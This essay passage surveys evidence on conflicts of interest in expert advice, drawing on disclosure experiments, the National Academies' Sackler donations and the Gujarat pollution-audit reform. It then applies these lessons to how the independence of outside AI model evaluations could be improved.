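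Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The others earned more when the guess was too high, and in one of these groups a note in bold type disclosed this incentive to the estimator. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
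| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4. Estimators who saw the disclosure departed from the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who did not, and that difference could have been due to chance. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel entitled to exaggerate once listeners have been warned.

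People tended to guess too low on the jars, which complicates the result. The inflated advice therefore brought the average guess in the group given the disclosure almost exactly to the true average. But individual guesses in that group were more scattered and further from the truth than those of estimators who had received no warning.

Other experiments gave different results. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts* reports that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

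Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point applies to expert reports because their authors usually believe what they write.

Disclosure may do more good before anyone gives advice, by discouraging advisers from accepting conflicts of interest. Medical Xpress (2014) describes experiments in which advisers could refuse the payment that created the conflict. Knowing they would have to disclose the payment encouraged them to refuse it, and their advice was less biased. A think tank that has to name its donors might similarly turn down an embarrassing gift. But many authors can't avoid the conflict because it comes with their job.

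### How far readers discount a conflicted paper

Students guessing the value of coins have little information. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) instead asked economists and a representative sample of 1,500 Americans about research papers. Respondents read a paper's main finding and said how much they believed it. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest and said how this changed their trust.

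On average, trust fell by 28%. The type of conflict mattered more than the amount of money:

| What respondents learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company | −37% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee from such a company | −44% |
| The data were private | −20% |
| The data were private and the provider could review the results | −52% |
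| The data were private but the provider had waived its right to review | +12% |
| The data were public | +4% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Respondents picked phrases such as "somewhat" or "seriously", and the researchers chose to count these as changes of 20% and 50%. Other values would have changed the size of the effects, but probably not their order.

Barrios and colleagues also estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 39% less to readers than an otherwise identical paper without a conflict. This is more than 28% because they assume that readers were already somewhat suspicious. They found potential conflicts in 39% of the papers that a leading economics journal published from 2019 to 2023. (It is a coincidence that both figures are 39%.)

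Suppose readers' trust in a paper starts at 100 and falls to 72 when they learn it has a conflict of interest. If they already knew that 39% of papers had one, the initial 100 was an average of 72 for those papers and about 118 for the rest (0.39 × 72 + 0.61 × 118 ≈ 100). They therefore trust a conflicted paper about 61% as much as one without a conflict (72 / 118). If they had expected no conflicts, the figure would be 72%.

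Discounting a report because of its author's ties makes readers more accurate only if the discount matches the actual bias. Barrios and colleagues calculated that a perfectly rational reader should trust central bankers' studies of quantitative easing 16% less, given the gap that Fabo and his co-authors had found. They say respondents reduced their trust by about that much in the most similar case, which involved an expert witness for the government. But that is one comparison, and economists still dispute the size of the gap.

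Experts also seem more lenient about conflicts of interest in their own field. When the author had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust in a study on financial trading fell by 36% among economists who study industry and competition, but by only 15% among financial economists. The financial economists may have known that such work is sound, or been reluctant to think badly of colleagues. A panel of only specialists could be similarly lenient.

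Survey answers may not match how people use research. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between papers with and without conflicts of interest in two economics journals. They suggest that good editors may have screened out the biased papers. According to Barrios and colleagues, *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) found that disclosing a conflict made a medical journal article 7% to 16.5% less likely to enter a database of important research for family doctors.

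These safeguards don't help if the disclosures are incomplete, and only 2% of the economists in the survey thought that their profession disclosed its conflicts properly. Transparify tries to improve disclosure by rating think tanks, giving up to five stars to those that publish who funds them and how much. The stars measure openness rather than accuracy, so a think tank that depends entirely on one sponsor can earn all five by disclosing that funding.

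### Excluding conflicted experts

Sah (2023) argues in *The paradox of disclosure* that policy should move from revealing conflicts to resolving them. One way is to keep people with conflicts off the panel. There is some evidence that this helps, since the link between FDA advisers' conflicts and their recommendations seemed weaker after the agency tightened its rules in 2008. But when expertise is scarce, exclusion can leave a panel without enough experts. More than half of the people who wrote the Danish medical guidelines had a conflict, so a strict ban would have removed most of them.

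A panel can still use some of what experts with conflicts of interest know by questioning them without letting them draft the report or vote. These experts could still mislead the panel, but the people writing the conclusions would have less reason to go along with them.

Rules about members do not cover the institution's own income, as the case of the National Academies shows. These private American bodies advise the White House and Congress on science and medicine, and they wrote the guidance on conflicts of interest described earlier. From 2000 to 2017 one of them, the National Academy of Sciences, accepted donations from members of the Sackler family, some of whom were involved with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. *The Progressive* used the Academies' own accounts to report at least $14 million of these gifts. In 2023, *Sacklers gave millions to institution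 that advises on opioid policy*, an article by Jewett in the *New York Times*, brought them to much wider attention. The Partnership to End Addiction put the total at about $19 million.

In 2011 the Academies published a report claiming that 100 million Americans suffered from chronic pain. Drug companies used this figure, which proved much too high, to help sell opioids. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, notes that the Academies later formed a committee on opioid prescribing around the time they received a $10 million Sackler donation. The Academies removed four people from the committee before it began work because of their ties to opioid manufacturers.

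The National Academies' *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) says the Sackler money had never supported an advisory study and the governing council had frozen it in 2019. This answers the charge that the family paid for the reports. It does not address whether the hope of another gift influenced the choice of topics or committee members, though the timing of a donation does not show that it did. The estimate of 100 million could have been an honest mistake that happened to suit a donor.

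*Members press National Academies on Sackler donations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a letter in which more than 75 dissatisfied members of the Academies asked how people whose non-profits had received heavy funding from Purdue had been chosen to advise the government. *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*, in Artdaily, adds that other publications had identified further committee members with links to the company, so removing four people evidently had not eliminated every tie.

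In 2024 the Academy asked a court to let it use the Sackler money for other purposes. Its president, Marcia McNutt, said it had been "impossible to use the funds" in keeping with the Academy's mission, according to the National Academies. The Culture Newspaper reports in *National Sciences Academy Asks Court to Strip Sackler Name From Endowment* that a family spokesman said the family supported the change. Repurposing the money may protect the Academy's reputation, but it comes too late to affect the opioid reports.

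### Changing who chooses and pays the assessor

A more thorough safeguard is to stop an organisation from choosing and paying its own assessor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

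The researchers worked with the state regulator and divided 473 plants at random. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within two weeks.
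4. In the second year they paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some control plants. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report such a false reading.

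Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations under the new rules, when the plant was no longer their client. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the reformed group then cut their pollution, and about six months after the last audits their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the control plants. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Water pollution fell clearly, but the fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also have been due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

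The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect. Duflo and her co-authors argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep getting work even with some checks, and if nobody repeated the readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor.

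More frequent inspections were not enough by themselves to reduce pollution. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report to a funder, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a separate test in which government inspectors increased their visits from two to four a year. The inspectors found more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought too many steps still separated an inspection from punishment.

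The Gujarat reform would be harder to apply to expert reports, because nobody can check a recommendation on whether to allow scooters the way a second engineer can remeasure a chimney ten days later. Gujarat's auditors were also falsifying numbers, which is a cruder problem than an honest author's sympathy for a client. Still, a city could adopt parts of the reform by collecting money from scooter companies, choosing a qualified research team by lot, and paying another team to redo one of the first team's main calculations. The researchers would no longer depend on a scooter company for their next contract, although they might still try to please the city.

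### Registered methods, dissent and joint work

Registering a study and its methods in advance lets outsiders notice when the results never appear or the analysis changes. In Oostrom's data, the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank after leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. Other things also changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole decline. A public register of commissioned policy reports would let people count the ones that were never published, but it would not stop a sponsor from choosing a convenient question.

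Published dissent can show readers that a panel agreed less than its summary suggests. It is useful only if dissenters explain which evidence they interpret differently. A sponsor that picks members with the same outlook will get few dissents, and a sponsor that wants to delay action can appoint someone to object to everything.

Joint work by opponents is a stronger safeguard, because both sides have to agree on a test before they know its result. The experiment by Babcock and her colleagues offers some indirect support, since people who listed the weaknesses in their own case made much less biased predictions. A good opponent will point out such weaknesses even if the author doesn't want to hear them. But the two sides may agree only on a vague text, or spend months arguing about the method.

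### AI audits and embedded evaluators

Outside assessments of AI models still resemble Gujarat's old system in some ways, even when the company does not pay. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example because METR published some of its terms:

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's reform | METR's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selected the assessor? | The plant | A random draw | OpenAI and METR, by agreement |
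| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors, with free tokens from AI companies |
| Who granted access? | The plant, under a legal duty | The plant, under a legal duty | OpenAI, voluntarily |
| Who controlled the report? | The auditor, who sent it to the plant and regulator | The auditor, who sent it to the plant and regulator | METR, but OpenAI had to approve publication |

In Barrios and colleagues' survey, conditions like OpenAI's right to approve the post reduced trust in papers the most. A company could remove much of the doubt by limiting its review to a list of confidential facts agreed in advance and letting the evaluator publish everything else.

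Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could see failed tests and internal disagreements that never reach a published report. This would address missing evidence better than any disclosure form. But the evaluators would also work every day beside the people they assess, who may become friends or future employers. Because the commitments are voluntary, each company still decides whom to admit and can end the arrangement. The evaluators' independence will depend on who pays them, how much notice the company must give before withdrawing access, and whether they can publish unwelcome findings without permission.

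States have begun to set rules too, with an audit law in Illinois and a registry of AI auditors in California. A legal duty makes it harder for a company to refuse an assessment, and a registry can help keep out unqualified firms. But even with both, an auditor has a reason to please a company that picks it, pays it and can replace it the next year. Gujarat already required audits and had a list of certified auditors, yet auditors still falsely reported nearly a third of readings as within the limit.

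*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in a White House accord of 29 September. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but it is voluntary. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that this is a serious weakness, because plants there cut pollution when they expected honest reports to reach a regulator that could punish them. An auditor might accurately describe a dangerous model without affecting whether the company releases it.

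Under a closer copy of the Gujarat reform, AI companies would pay into a common fund and a public body would choose the evaluators. Random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat, because few organisations can test the most advanced models and they tend to know one another. Repeating some of the tests would be more practical. A second evaluator could rerun a fifth of them without telling the first which ones, if the company gave both the same version of the model.
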